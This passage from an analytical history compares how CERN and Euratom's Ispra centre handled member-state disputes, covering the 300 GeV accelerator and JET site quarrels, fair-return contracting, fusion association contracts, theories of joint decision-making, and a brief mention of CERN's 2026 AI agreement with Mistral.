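CERN's amended convention keeps this principle but requires each member to take part in at least one basic programme. The council can also set a minimum period of participation and a spending limit for a programme, and any participant can veto a later change to either. Any member can also still veto the admission of a new member or an amendment to the convention. These vetoes protect a member from paying more than it agreed to, but they don't let it stop work the others want to do.

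### Nine countries want the same accelerator

These rules can't make a government pay for a new machine. In the 1960s Europe's physicists wanted an accelerator that could reach 300 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), a unit of particle energy. The Proton Synchrotron reached 28 GeV. Almost everyone assumed the new machine needed a new site. The land near Geneva looked too cramped, and many people felt another region should now get the contracts and technical benefits they expected such a centre to bring. Nine governments offered 22 sites between them.

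CERN's council tried to make the choice of site a technical one. It appointed three respected delegates from countries that had not offered a site, and they scored each location on its ground, its technical services and how pleasant it would be to live there. The French and Italian sites each came top in two of the three categories. Every government except France's sent in criticisms. Belgium complained that adding up scores for the hardness of the rock, the climate and the housing was bound to be partly subjective.

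In November 1967 West Germany's atomic energy advisory committee suggested that CERN's design was out of date and too expensive compared with a new American one. Previous objections had been about money, and this was the first time a member state had openly questioned CERN's technical judgement. The committee included industrialists and officials, and particle physicists were a minority of its academic members. The committee also wanted a fair return on Germany's contributions and a bigger role for industry. It withdrew most of its technical criticisms the following February, but the council had already missed its chance to decide in December.

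Britain, which paid about a quarter of CERN's budget, refused to join the project in June 1968. Pestre attributes this to Britain's financial troubles and to politics, since de Gaulle had just vetoed its entry into the Common Market. According to Hansard (1968), the record of British parliamentary debates, a minister told the House of Commons that the government had also examined the project's industrial implications. In another debate recorded in Hansard, a member said Europeans had attacked Britain for refusing exactly the kind of technological cooperation it said it wanted.

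The other countries carried on without Britain, cutting the planned cost from 1,776 million to 1,335 million Swiss francs. They put John Adams, the British engineer who had built the Proton Synchrotron, in charge of the project. By December 1969 six of them were ready to pay, but West Germany added that its cabinet would reconsider if the machine was not built at Drensteinfurt, the German site. The ministers planned to settle the matter in Geneva at the end of January 1970. A few days before the meeting West Germany asked for a postponement, and the ministers never met. The archives were still closed when Pestre wrote, but he thinks the German government had realised that Drensteinfurt would lose.

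So West Germany stopped the project twice, although it had no legal veto. It was one of the largest contributors, and after Britain's refusal the remaining governments could hardly have paid for the machine without German money. CERN's voting rules protect work that members have already agreed to fund, but are much less useful when the laboratory needs new money.

### Adams moves the machine to Geneva

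In February 1970 Adams wrote a note proposing to build the accelerator next to the existing laboratory. His first version had a smaller ring with only half its magnets installed. It would reach 150 GeV, and magnets could be added in the gaps later to raise the energy. Over the next few weeks he and his colleagues decided to put the ring in a tunnel about 30 metres underground, which removed most of the difficulty with the land. They would use the Proton Synchrotron to accelerate the protons before they entered the new ring, and would run the first experiments in a hall that CERN was already equipping. In March Adams estimated the additional cost at 750 million francs, roughly half that of the earlier plan.

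The physicists objected to 150 GeV because they expected the Americans to have 400 GeV by 1972. They accepted the site but asked for a bigger ring, which used up some of the saving. By October the plan needed about two thirds as much new money as a separate site, according to Europhysics News (1970). Britain joined in December under its new Conservative government. The council approved the project in February 1971, with only Denmark and Greece staying out, and the accelerator reached 400 GeV in June 1976. Europhysics News (1976) concluded that Adams's proposal had reunited the member states and recouped the "wasted" years.

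CERN's *This month 50 years ago…* (2019) credits Adams with showing that the Geneva site made the most financial and technological sense. That is true, but the idea was not new, and governments accepted it partly for political reasons. Colin Ramm, who headed one of CERN's divisions, had argued for the Geneva site since 1961. In 1966, a committee of physicists considered using the old accelerator to feed the new one, but rejected the idea because they thought it would disrupt existing work without saving much. Governments also had little interest in a cheap site near Geneva while each still hoped to win the machine. It became attractive once they saw that none of the nine could win without a fight.

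The Geneva plan worked as a compromise because no government had to accept a rival winning a new national laboratory, and the lower cost made it easier for Britain to return. ORGEL's supporters had no similar solution, since moving a reactor to a neutral site would not have stopped it from competing with the reactors that French or German companies wanted to sell.

CERN also had several years of agreed work to do while its members argued about its largest new project. Its existing accelerator was running, and in 1965 the council had approved another machine, the Intersecting Storage Rings, in which two beams of protons would collide. CERN therefore did not stall in these years, although the disputed project was stuck for about as long as Ispra later went without a proper programme.

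Pestre gives more weight to people. The council's delegates were supposed to control CERN on behalf of their governments, but they often lobbied their governments on behalf of CERN, and some of the founders held key posts for almost twenty years. When Britain refused to join in 1968, its own delegate, Brian Flowers, publicly regretted the decision and hoped the others would go ahead. Pestre also warns against seeing the result as inevitable, because the project nearly collapsed several times, and this is a fair caution about any account that relies on rules alone. But CERN's lobby was already losing influence by 1967, as ministries took more control of science, and it could not prevent the failure of January 1970. The project recovered when Adams offered the governments a cheaper proposal.

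### Contracts and contributions

The German committee's demand for a fair return had some effect. When CERN, France and West Germany agreed to build a large bubble chamber, a detector that makes particle tracks visible, they accepted more or less explicitly that each country should get its share of the contracts. Industry also helped build the chamber's superconducting magnet.

CERN's general purchasing rules are milder. It normally buys equipment from the lowest bidder that meets the specification. If that bidder comes from a country that already receives a good share of CERN's orders, a slightly more expensive bidder from an under-represented country can take the contract by matching the lowest price, so CERN pays the same either way. Euratom's members wanted a fair return on each project, whereas CERN can even out the shares over many purchases.

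Members have kept pressing for savings, and some have left or threatened to leave. Spain left in 1969 and came back in 1983. Britain reviewed its membership in the mid-1980s because of the cost. In 1996 Germany led a push for lower contributions, and the council cut them while CERN was preparing to build the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), now its main machine. Austria announced in 2009 that it would leave but changed its mind within two weeks.

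None of these episodes left CERN without a programme. Spain's departure is the most telling, because it shows that a member that had lost interest could leave. France wanted to shrink Ispra drastically in 1971, but it had no similar way to stop paying for the centre, so it argued about the programme instead. Money was sometimes tighter in the physicists' home laboratories than at CERN. *The relationship between CERN and its visitors in the 1970s* (Krige, 1990) quotes a speaker who thought that the home laboratories had even greater difficulties than CERN. That is only one person's impression, but it is the opposite of what happened with Euratom, whose members protected their national programmes first.

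### The next collider and the Mistral agreement

CERN now faces a larger version of the 300 GeV problem. It wants to succeed the LHC with the Future Circular Collider, a ring about 91 kilometres long. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported in October that the project will cost about 16 billion euros and faces difficult funding negotiations. *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) describes the science as settled and the funding as still unresolved. Particle physicist Florencia Canelli also considers the scientific case clear but thinks construction is far from guaranteed. Her article, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (2026), begins with the gloom among American physicists after Congress cancelled their Superconducting Super Collider in 1993.

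The difficulty this time is the price, where CERN's rules are weakest for the same reason as in 1970. The members are not competing over the site, because the tunnel would run under the Geneva region. If they refused to pay, CERN would not stall immediately, since an upgraded LHC should start up around 2030 and will give physicists years of work. But CERN would eventually have to find another purpose for a large staff and an ageing machine. That would be the closest it has come to Ispra's position in 1969, although CERN would have a much clearer mission and far more users.

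CERN has also moved closer to industry. On 15 October 2026 it announced that it had signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French company that develops large AI models. They plan to train a "Large Physics Model" on billions of simulated proton collisions. The model would reconstruct what happened in a collision, identify particles and flag unexpected signals, tasks for which physicists currently use a chain of separate programs. CERN contributes its data and knowledge of physics, and Mistral its experience of training large models.

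This is a small test of the publication rule. Enrica Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, said that the new capabilities could serve all physicists and be shared. But the announcement gives no terms for who will own the model or how Mistral may use the methods it learns. A model that only reconstructs particle collisions is unlikely to cause a quarrel, but if the work gave Mistral an advantage in its other products, members with AI companies of their own would have reason to ask what they were getting in return. The agreement is far more modest than the proposals for a "CERN for AI", because CERN is not trying to build a general-purpose model.

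### Was the science really worthless to industry?

The governments that founded CERN believed that physics had commercial value. People usually explain CERN's success by saying that pure science has none, so governments had nothing to fight over. That is roughly true of particle physics today, but Krige explains that in the late 1940s high-energy physics was not yet a separate field from nuclear research, and that to most people physics meant reactors and bombs. Raoul Dautry, who ran France's atomic energy commission and was one of CERN's early promoters, told a conference in 1949 that uranium might replace coal within decades and that European industries without it would have to close.

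Governments paid for CERN because they believed it would be useful. In public the scientists played down any link with the bomb, but according to Guzzetti they also exploited governments' interest in the possible long-term military uses of the research. He thinks interest in nuclear energy also helped to get CERN founded. Kowarski likewise says the founders chose accelerators partly because the work might help the national atomic programmes.

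The benefits member governments expected from CERN, mainly trained physicists and general knowledge, could go to every member at once. What a French physicist learned there was still just as useful to a German one. Reactor designs competed with each other, because an electricity company that bought one would not buy its rival. The dispute over the 300 GeV machine fits this explanation well. The science was as pure as before, but only one country could have the new laboratory, and the governments argued for years over where to put it.

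CERN also had national competitors. In the 1960s France was considering a national 45 GeV accelerator, and some French physicists suspected that Britain and West Germany were unenthusiastic about the joint machine because they had new ones at home. These national machines were much smaller than the one CERN wanted, so they could weaken a government's interest in the joint project but not replace it. Ispra had no such advantage over the French and German nuclear programmes.

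## What theory says about governments that share a laboratory

Euratom's founders expected sharing a laboratory to work because of a theory called functionalism, which held that governments that cooperate on a narrow technical task acquire common interests, and that these slowly move them towards political union. In 1958 the American political scientist Ernst Haas called the mechanism "spill over". Once a joint body makes decisions in one field, the companies and unions it affects start lobbying it and shift their loyalties to it, and governments that resist lose support.

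Atomic energy looked like a good place to begin. According to Guzzetti, the treaty's negotiators saw it as "virgin territory" and hoped to act before there were established companies to protect, as there were in coal and steel, where the old cartels had survived the war.

Functionalist theory implies that a joint laboratory should take on more work over time, but Euratom took on less. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, argues that the functionalists paid too little attention to who made the decisions. National ministers still made them, so companies that wanted something from Europe had to persuade their own governments. *Rethinking Nuclear Integration. Euratom, Italy and France and the Nuclear Business (1957-1973)* offers a different criticism, that governments could not integrate the nuclear industry without first integrating several other things it depended on. It also objects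 to calling Euratom a failure. That objection may be fair to Euratom as a whole, but cooperation still did not spread as the functionalists predicted.

### A treaty each government could read its own way

Other writers start with the ambiguity of Euratom's purpose. Nau (1975), in *Collective responses to R&D problems in Western Europe*, cites Jaroslav Polach, author of one of the first books on Euratom. Polach observed that many saw Euratom as a way for its six member states to gain "political, economic, and atomic equality" with the existing atomic powers. Yet the "three wise men" had told the governments to build their programme on close ties with other countries.

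The governments' aims differed just as much. France hoped Euratom would restrain West Germany's nuclear programme and help pay for an enrichment plant, according to CVCE, while its partners cared more about whether nuclear power would be profitable. Drawing on Lawrence Scheinman's study of French atomic policy, Nau explains that the swing groups in the French parliament backed the treaty only once it was clear that France could still develop nuclear weapons.

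A vague purpose makes a treaty easier to sign, because each government can assume that the laboratory will do what it wants. Their disagreements emerge when they have to choose what to fund. This explanation therefore predicts an easy founding and a bitter first budget review, which is roughly what happened to Euratom between 1957 and the quarrel of May 1965. The treaty's research annex covered eight broad fields, from raw materials to the economics of energy. Guzzetti adds that Euratom tried simultaneously to promote national programmes, fill their gaps and coordinate them.

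But the governments may have left the purpose vague because they already disagreed. In that case a clearer treaty would not have saved Ispra, because some of them would not have signed it.

### Rivals and unequal partners

Henry Nau, who studied national politics and reactor development, compares two periods in a 1975 article. Between 1955 and 1958, European governments responded to their shared research problems by creating Euratom and a looser nuclear agency with more members. Between 1968 and 1973, they resisted creating new organisations. The main governments had unequal resources in the earlier period and emphasised different aspects of the problem. By the later period, their resources were roughly equal and they emphasised the same aspects. Nau concludes that unequal governments may find it easier to create a joint organisation because they complement one another, while similar ones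 compete. It follows that joint projects should get harder as the members' own programmes catch up with each other.

Two periods are a very small sample. The governments of 1968 had also just seen Euratom fall apart, and they might have resisted new organisations for that reason alone.

Nau (1972) provides stronger evidence from inside Euratom in *The Practice of Interdependence in the Research and Development Sector*, which studied its work on fast breeder reactors. Euratom did this work mainly through separate association contracts with France, West Germany and Italy, under which it paid part of a national laboratory's programme and sent staff to work there. None of the three programmes spent more than 10 per cent of its money abroad. West Germany's spent barely 1 per cent and Italy's spent nothing. German officials also had a rule that whatever they did internationally, they must do at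 home on at least twice the scale. The ratio later rose to about four to one.

French and German scientists disagreed along national lines about whether heavy-water reactors should use one large pressure vessel or many pressure tubes. This is some evidence against the functionalists' view that technical work creates common interests.

*How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom* assumes that differences between national industries are an obstacle to a common industrial policy and a common reactor, which seems to contradict Nau's conclusion. Both could be right, because inequality may help governments to found an organisation but later make it harder for them to choose a product. A country without a reactor industry will gladly join a project in the hope of getting one, but countries that already have one have little reason to help it.

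Another explanation puts less weight on governments. *A Cross-National Comparison of Nuclear Reactor Development Strategies* (DeLeon, 1976) concludes that a reactor design spread widely only if the government agency, the electricity companies and the builders worked closely together. Euratom had little contact with the future builders or customers, so ORGEL would have been in trouble even if the six governments had agreed about everything. DeLeon also found that the most successful countries typically developed several types of reactor, which suggests that backing more than one design was not in itself a mistake.

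### When a member should vote yes

A simple model makes these arguments easier to compare. Suppose a government is deciding whether to vote for a joint project, and it puts a money value on four things:

- *b*, its share of the benefit from the results
- *r*, what the project spends on its territory
- *c*, its contribution to the cost
- *d*, the harm to its own industry

The government gains from the project or breaks even if *b + r − c − d* is zero or more. If the decision must be unanimous, this has to be true for every member. Suppose five members would each gain 20 million from a project and the sixth would lose 1 million. Together they would be 99 million better off, but the sixth votes no and the project fails.

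The other five could solve this by paying the sixth 1 million or a little more. Fair return is a crude version of this, since it compensates members with contracts. But a project can't spend more than its members pay in, so the total of *r* can't exceed the total of *c*. Moving contracts around can make one member better off only at another's expense.

If every member got back exactly what it paid, *r* and *c* would cancel out, and each member's decision would depend only on whether *b* was at least as large as *d*. Fair return can therefore settle a dispute about contributions, but it cannot persuade a member whose industry would lose more than the country gained from the results. It may even reduce *b* for everyone, because awarding contracts by nationality tends to raise prices and scatter the work.

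The benefit can be political. Nau notes that a leading country may accept a technical loss in return for political gains. For the French government of 1957, *b* included some control over West Germany and progress towards a united Europe. De Gaulle valued a united Europe much less, so the benefit to France probably fell in 1958 without any change in the research.

### Who got their money back

Euratom's second programme, worth 425 million units of account, shows how hard it was to achieve fair return. The table compares what each country owed with the budget lines for research sites on its territory. It counts all of ORGEL's 57 million as spending at Ispra.

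| Member | Share (%) | Contribution (million) | Budget for sites it hosted (million) | Difference (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 30 | 127.5 | 0 | −127.5 |
| West Germany | 30 | 127.5 | 28 (Karlsruhe) | −99.5 |
| Italy | 23 | 97.8 | 132 (Ispra and ORGEL) | +34.2 |
| Belgium | 9.9 | 42.1 | 11 (Geel) | −31.1 |
| Netherlands | 6.9 | 29.3 | 27.5 (Petten) | −1.8 |
| Luxembourg | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

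The Netherlands almost broke even and Italy came out well ahead. France hosted nothing, though partly by its own choice.

These figures leave out more than half of the programme. The sites and ORGEL account for 198.5 million, and the other 226.5 million went to budget lines such as fast reactors and fusion. Much of that money reached national laboratories through association contracts, including the French centre at Cadarache, which was building the Rapsodie fast reactor. Guzzetti puts Euratom's spending on all outside contracts between 1958 and 1967 at about 350 million, mostly on association contracts. Belgium also had a test reactor at Mol, with its own budget line of 12 million. Italy's figure is too high, because some of the ORGEL money went to contractors in other countries, including the Franco-German group that designed ESSOR.

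Even so, not every country could have broken even. France and West Germany were together 227 million units of account short, slightly more than all the money that was left. To come close to breaking even, they would have needed practically all of it, leaving nothing for Belgium's test reactor or for Dragon, a gas-cooled reactor in Britain that Euratom helped to fund.

Spending is also a poor measure of gain, and a government that counted every contract as pure profit overstated its benefit. Nuclear engineers were scarce in the early 1960s, so a country whose engineers worked for Euratom lost the work they would otherwise have done at home.

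The countries that demanded fair return were Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which include the two that do best in the table. If the model is right, they wanted contracts because they had no large nuclear programmes and so expected little direct benefit from the research. France replied that the gap between their industries and its own had existed before Euratom, and that they could legitimately expect knowledge but not orders. By contrast, West Germany's companies could use what they learned. The country was almost 100 million short on this count, yet Guzzetti thinks it gained more than any other from Euratom and the American agreements.

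### Scharpf's joint-decision trap

Under a unanimity rule, no member has to accept a decision that makes it worse off. Scharpf, a German political scientist, argues that this makes unanimity safe for a single decision but not for a permanent organisation. Much depends on what happens if the members fail to agree, which he calls the "default condition".

If governments can't agree on founding an organisation, each goes its own way, so a government will join only if it expects to gain or if others offer it something else it wants. Pierre Uri, a French economist whom Guzzetti quotes, recalled that West Germany accepted Euratom on condition that the Common Market came with it. Once the Common Market existed, France could hardly offer it again in return for German support on reactors.

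Once the organisation is running, if members fail to agree, the existing arrangement usually continues. As circumstances change, the old policy fits them less well, but a single member that still prefers it can keep it in place. Scharpf calls this the joint-decision trap. It arises only when national governments make the joint decisions themselves and must be unanimous or nearly so.

To account for this, the model should have each government compare *b + r − c − d* with what it would get without an agreement, instead of with zero. When the governments deadlocked over Ispra in 1971, Italy still had a laboratory on its soil and France still had to pay. That is why renewing the old programme was the easiest thing to agree on.

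Scharpf found the same pattern in West Germany, where the federal government and the states, or Länder, jointly planned and paid for some programmes from 1969. One subsidised industry in poor, mostly rural regions. After the recession of 1974, some old industrial regions had much worse unemployment than the places receiving the money, but the governments could not agree to move it to them. Each state treated what it already received as the least it would accept, so the federal government had to pay for new programmes on top of the old ones.

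Compensation should solve this problem too, but Scharpf gives several reasons it often fails. Some losses, such as a loss of sovereignty, have no obvious price. Others are too uncertain to calculate, and sometimes there is no overall gain to pay compensation from. ORGEL's difficulty was mostly uncertainty. A prototype had a definite cost, but nobody could say how many orders it might take from a German company ten years later. Euratom also had less to trade than the Common Market, where France and West Germany could balance gains for French farmers against gains for German industry.

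He thinks members can do better by treating the work as a common problem, but only if they can decide what to do separately from who pays and who benefits. A government that thinks the division of costs and benefits is unfair will use its veto on the work to get a better share. Fair return meant that Euratom's members could hardly discuss a reactor without also discussing contracts.

Only part of Scharpf's argument applies to laboratories. His account of why members can't change a joint programme fits Ispra very well, but he also expects such programmes to spend too much, because each government gets the full political credit while paying only part of the cost. Euratom had the opposite problem, since its members refused most of the extra money it asked for. Scharpf was thinking of programmes like hospital building and farm subsidies, which have large, well-organised groups behind them, whereas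 reactor physicists had much less influence on elections.

### What the theories cannot explain about CERN

CERN is the best example of the technical cooperation that functionalists recommended, yet it led to very little political integration. It didn't sign a scientific cooperation agreement with the European Commission until 1994, forty years after its founding. Functionalists can explain why governments might enjoy working together at CERN, but not why this led to so little cooperation beyond science.

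Ambiguity is not enough to stall a laboratory either. CERN's founders also had mixed motives. Guzzetti notes that the European cause helped win approval in many countries, while Britain and Sweden explicitly rejected it. These differences did little harm because all the founders agreed to build the same two accelerators. Agreement on the laboratory's task seems to be what matters, even if members want it for quite different reasons.

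In 1971 Britain, France and West Germany all agreed to pay for CERN's new accelerator, which is hard to reconcile with Nau's argument about similar members. The three countries competed in physics as well as in industry, and they agreed during a period when, according to Nau, governments were resisting new organisations. He could reply that CERN was not a new organisation. Still, competition between members clearly did less damage at CERN than at Euratom, and the members' similarity cannot explain the difference.

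Scharpf's theory only partly fits CERN. He expects governments to act as if they need unanimity even when the law allows a majority vote, because each fears being outvoted later. German states did this repeatedly, but CERN's members generally did not, although West Germany twice stopped the new accelerator without a legal veto. Scharpf excludes organisations that members can easily leave, which helps explain why CERN's members were not trapped, but not why most of them stayed and kept paying.

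The simple model does better at CERN, where *d* was close to zero and one member's benefit did not reduce another's. The dispute over where to put the accelerator was an argument about *r*. But the model treats each government as one person doing a calculation, so it cannot represent the CERN delegates who lobbied their own governments, and their influence would be hard to quantify.

### Six conditions to test

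Together, these theories suggest six conditions that make a stall more likely. An observer could look for each one before knowing how a laboratory turned out.

1. An unsettled mission. The members fund the laboratory before they agree on a specific task, so each expects a different benefit. A good test is whether the founding documents name something that the staff could clearly finish or fail to finish, as CERN's did with its accelerators. If this condition matters, trouble should come at the first serious budget review or when the first project ends.

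2. Rival industries already in place. At least one member has a company or agency that would lose sales or funding if the joint project succeeded, which makes *d* large. The rival has to exist before the trouble starts, because a company that appears afterwards may be a result of the stall.

3. Results that one nation can capture. One member's gain reduces another's, as it does when only one country's industry can win an order. Secret military results would have the same effect. So would a valuable site, which is why even a pure science laboratory can meet this condition for a while.

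4. A veto over each budget. One member can hold up money for work that has already begun. This is more dangerous than a veto over new projects, since it lets a government reopen an old bargain every year. Majority voting, as at CERN, removes the legal veto, and so can votes weighted by investment, as in the satellite organisation Intelsat, but a member that pays a large enough share may still have one in practice.

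5. Better options at home. A member can get much the same benefit from its own programme, so it loses little if the joint one fails. This is different from having a rival industry. The national accelerator that France considered in the 1960s would have given French physicists an alternative to CERN, but no French company stood to lose if CERN succeeded. The German rule about spending twice as much at home is the kind of evidence to look for.

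6. A field that moves faster than the laboratory. The value of the results falls while the members are still deciding what to do. This happened to ORGEL while light water reactors were already on sale. The relevant comparison is between the time the laboratory needs to go from a proposal to a usable result and the time its competitors need to overtake that result.

All six were present at Ispra, so the most useful further cases would be joint projects with only some of them. These projects would have either a valuable product but no established national competitor, or strong competitors but results that everyone could use.

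## Successes and failures inside the same organisation

Comparing CERN with Ispra cannot isolate why CERN succeeded and Ispra stalled, because many differences between them could explain it, alone or together. They had different members, voting rules and exit options for dissatisfied governments. CERN's founders chose their machines first and built them on one site, whereas Euratom chose its reactor late and spread its research centre over four countries. CERN had nothing to sell, while Ispra was designing a reactor for a market that already had suppliers.

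Comparisons inside one organisation involve far fewer differences than comparisons between organisations, although each pair below still differs in more than one respect. Euratom paid for both fission and fusion research under the same treaty and the same Council. CERN considered working on fusion in 1958, under the rules that served it well in particle physics. The JRC had four establishments, and after 1969 two kept working while the other two ran out of projects.

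### Fusion under the Euratom treaty

A fusion reactor has to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, at more than a hundred million degrees Celsius. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had researched fusion in secret, partly because of its links with the hydrogen bomb, until they released much of their work around a conference in Geneva in September 1958. The results were disappointing. According to *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025), a history based on CERN and British archives, one British scientist came home convinced that any short cut to a fusion reactor was a "fantasy". Felice Ippolito, who ran Italy's nuclear agency, reported that leading scientists thought the subject was still at a "university stage".

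Fusion was easier to share than fission. No electricity company was about to order a fusion power station, so no government had a supplier to protect. Curli (2022), in *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion*, points out that a common programme would spread the cost of very long-term research without raising the industrial questions that fission did.

Euratom still had to decide where to do the work. In September 1958 it put Donato Palumbo, an Italian theoretical physicist, in charge of fusion. Guéron, the director of research, wanted to put fusion in the JRC or let the French atomic energy commission, the CEA, coordinate it. Palumbo objected that a JRC programme would only add to those the members already had, and that the JRC's job was technology, while fusion was still basic physics. He and the Commission also expected a common fusion laboratory to cause political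 trouble among the six member states. They decided to pay for work in national laboratories instead, an arrangement partly copied from the American fusion programme.

### How an association contract worked

The fusion contracts typically lasted about three years. Euratom contributed money and staff, but the laboratories remained national institutions. In France, a management committee with equal numbers of members from Euratom and the CEA met every three months.

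The CEA signed the first fusion contract in 1959, for its centre at Fontenay-aux-Roses near Paris. Euratom paid 75 per cent. French work on fusion had hardly begun, so the partners drew up the country's first fusion programme within the contract. The staff grew from 61 in 1959 to 150 in 1961, about a third of them Euratom employees. When the partners renewed the contract in 1962, Euratom's share fell to 54 per cent.

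By then Euratom had contracts with five laboratories in four countries. In 1963 it paid 60 per cent at Frascati in Italy, 40 per cent at Jülich in West Germany and at the Dutch institute, and 33 per cent at Garching, near Munich. Guzzetti puts the average for all association contracts, including those outside fusion, at about 40 per cent.

Garching was the hardest to sign up. West Germany probably had the strongest fusion research among the six, and its scientists refused to work as subcontractors to the CEA, as the Italians had at first agreed to do. Werner Heisenberg, the Nobel laureate who led the German side, worried about "French predominance" and said he was less interested in Euratom's money than in contact with good foreign scientists. The Germans wanted Euratom to pay a third of the costs and supply no more than a third of the staff. They also wanted Garching's scientific director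 to approve publications and the Max Planck Society, which ran the institute, to own any inventions. Palumbo complained that this left Euratom "without any real power". Euratom accepted the German requests anyway, but the Max Planck Society rejected its text in July 1960. The two sides signed in January 1961, after the Germans agreed to a joint management committee.

So the contracts prevented a fight partly by giving Euratom little control. Curli notes that only part of German fusion research came under Euratom. Fair return remained an issue, and in 1964 the Italian nuclear agency began to question how Euratom was dividing the fusion money. Palumbo had to coordinate the work mostly by persuasion, through a liaison group, a committee of laboratory directors and grants for young researchers to move between laboratories.

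Euratom's fusion programme survived the crisis that stalled Ispra. The fusion contracts lapsed for a year in 1968, and then Euratom renewed all of them and added one with Belgium. In 1971 the Council approved a five-year fusion programme, while the rest of Euratom's research depended on annual renewals. That December it failed to agree on a three-year plan for the JRC. Euratom's institutions alone therefore cannot explain why Ispra stalled, because the same governments agreed on fusion under the same unanimity rule.

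### Was it the contracts or the market?

Fusion was much further from the market than ORGEL, and Euratom funded it in national laboratories instead of at a shared centre. Biology, the other programme that historians usually count as a success, had both advantages too, so it does not help show how much each one mattered.

Euratom funded both fusion and fast breeder reactors through association contracts, but French and German industry expected to sell breeders. The national breeder programmes went ahead but never produced a common reactor. *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom* describes how Euratom gave up the idea of its own commercial reactor and turned to research such as fusion.

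This suggests the two differences had separate effects. Paying for national work kept laboratories busy even where the members were industrial rivals, and Euratom's funding of the Dragon reactor in Britain continued through the crisis under a contract of this kind. But members agreed to build a large machine together only in fusion, where they were not yet competing for customers. The comparison is rough, since a breeder programme cost far more than plasma physics and governments would probably have guarded it more closely anyway.

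A technology's distance from the market can also shrink. CATF (2025), an environmental advocacy group, argues that recent advances have changed the timetable for commercial fusion, and it cites Mario Draghi's call, in his work on competitiveness, for a new European fusion strategy. If CATF is right, European governments may soon find fusion harder to share. CATF has an incentive to be optimistic about the timetable, but governments can start protecting an industry well before it sells anything.

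### Three years to choose a site for JET

In 1968 Soviet physicists reported remarkable results from a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold the plasma. Western scientists were sceptical until a team from Culham, Britain's fusion laboratory, took better instruments to Moscow and confirmed the measurements. Euratom's associated laboratories then began building tokamaks, and Euratom paid 45 per cent of the cost.

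They also wanted a much larger one that no single laboratory could build. A working group began planning it in 1971, and in 1973 the Council approved the design phase unusually fast, within a few months. By then Britain had joined the European Communities. A team of about thirty people under Paul-Henri Rebut, a French engineer, produced a nearly complete design for the Joint European Torus (JET) by May 1975. Construction would cost 135 million units of account, of which Euratom would pay 80 per cent, the host country 10 per cent and the associated laboratories 10 per cent.

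The search for a site had begun in May 1974 with a questionnaire about matters such as electricity supply, radiation safety and local services. The search produced seven candidates: two in France, two in West Germany, and one each in Belgium, Britain and Italy. Guzzetti thinks Ispra, the Italian candidate, best met the criteria. Scientists and politicians outside Italy strongly resisted it because Ispra had had a reputation for unreliable science and labour unrest since the crisis of the late 1960s. A stall can evidently damage a laboratory's chances of getting new work years after the original project has ended.

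That left Culham and Garching as the main contenders. The host's extra 10 per cent was only 13.5 million units of account, which deterred neither country. Research ministers failed to agree in February 1976. In the summer the foreign ministers supported a quick start but took no decision on the "vexed question" of the site, as a minister later told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1976). In March 1977 the research ministers formally narrowed the choice to Culham and Garching, but some governments wanted to settle how JET would be run before choosing (Hansard, 1977). That July, *Waiting for JET* (Europhysics News, 1977) reported that the physicists, disappointed by a London summit in June, were now hoping for a decision at a meeting of foreign ministers on 20 September. That date also passed without a decision.

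The countries did disagree about how to set up the organisation. France, West Germany and Britain wanted a company under the host country's law, as independent as possible of the Commission, which they blamed for earlier nuclear failures. The smaller countries wanted Euratom involved to protect them from the larger ones. The two sides compromised on a "Joint Undertaking", a legal form in the Euratom treaty that the Community had previously used for power stations.

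The Council chose Culham on 25 October 1977, after nine ministerial or summit meetings on the subject. Guzzetti attributes the decision to the hijacking of a Lufthansa airliner earlier that month. Britain had helped West Germany free the hostages at Mogadishu, and the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, was grateful enough to settle several disputes with Britain, including this one. The choice had already narrowed to two sites, so the governments might have settled it soon anyway, but Euratom's procedures had not produced a decision in more than three years.

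Fusion research at home continued while JET was stuck, much as CERN had kept running during the quarrel over its 300 GeV accelerator. In February 1976 the ministers who could not agree on JET's site released that year's money for the rest of the fusion programme, and in November they released the next four years' money, as another answer in Hansard (1977) records. The dispute also shows that a shared site can cause trouble by itself, because JET threatened no company, the physicists agreed on the design, and the members were already used to working together.

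The contracts may have helped hold the project together. In February 1977 a British MP suggested building up a British-based fusion programme at Culham, in cooperation with other countries. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, replied that Euratom's programme already included all of Culham's fusion work (Hansard, 1977). Britain could still have left, but it had no separate national programme to fall back on.

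The Council of the European Communities (1978) formally set up JET in May of that year. JET produced its first plasma in June 1983, and Guzzetti says that the builders kept to their deadlines and budget. *Milestones*, from the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, lists among JET's main results 16 megawatts of fusion power in 1997, then a world record. Employees of the Community and of the British host did similar work for very different pay, which was still causing problems in the 1990s. But JET met any reasonable test of a successful joint project, even though the governments took more than three years to choose its site.

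### CERN's fusion study group of 1958

Nearly twenty years before the Culham decision, CERN had a chance to bring European fusion research together. Adams, who was still building its Proton Synchrotron, invited several European researchers to discuss fusion in March 1958. Armand, Euratom's president, was looking for ways to work with CERN, and François de Rose, the French diplomat who chaired CERN's council, suggested plasma physics. CERN's managers had a practical reason to agree, because their accelerator was nearly finished and they were afraid of losing the engineers who had built it.

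They proposed a joint study group, with Euratom paying two thirds of the cost. The group would also consider whether Europe needed a common fusion centre. CERN's scientific advisers had doubts. Heisenberg warned that plasma physics would need an expensive new machine, and Patrick Blackett, the British adviser, thought it went beyond basic research and could lead to arguments about patents. The advisers supported the study after Edoardo Amaldi, their chairman, said it could leave out practical applications.

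CERN's council was harder to persuade. Seven of its twelve members did not belong to Euratom, and this majority blocked the proposal on 20 June. A week later the council adopted a British version, under which CERN would run the group alone, Euratom could only send observers, and the group could neither do research nor make binding recommendations.

Hof uses private letters to work out what the British wanted. Britain led Western Europe in fusion, opposed Euratom and was close to restoring its nuclear partnership with the United States, which it did by an agreement signed on 3 July. John Cockcroft, who ran the nuclear research centre at Harwell, wrote that Britain could not "stand aside" and leave the decision to others. H. L. Verry, an adviser to the British delegation, described its official role as mediation, but admitted in a confidential note that others might see it as "sabotage of the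 French and Italians' interest". He thought CERN's managers needed fusion or "some other attractive toy" to keep their staff.

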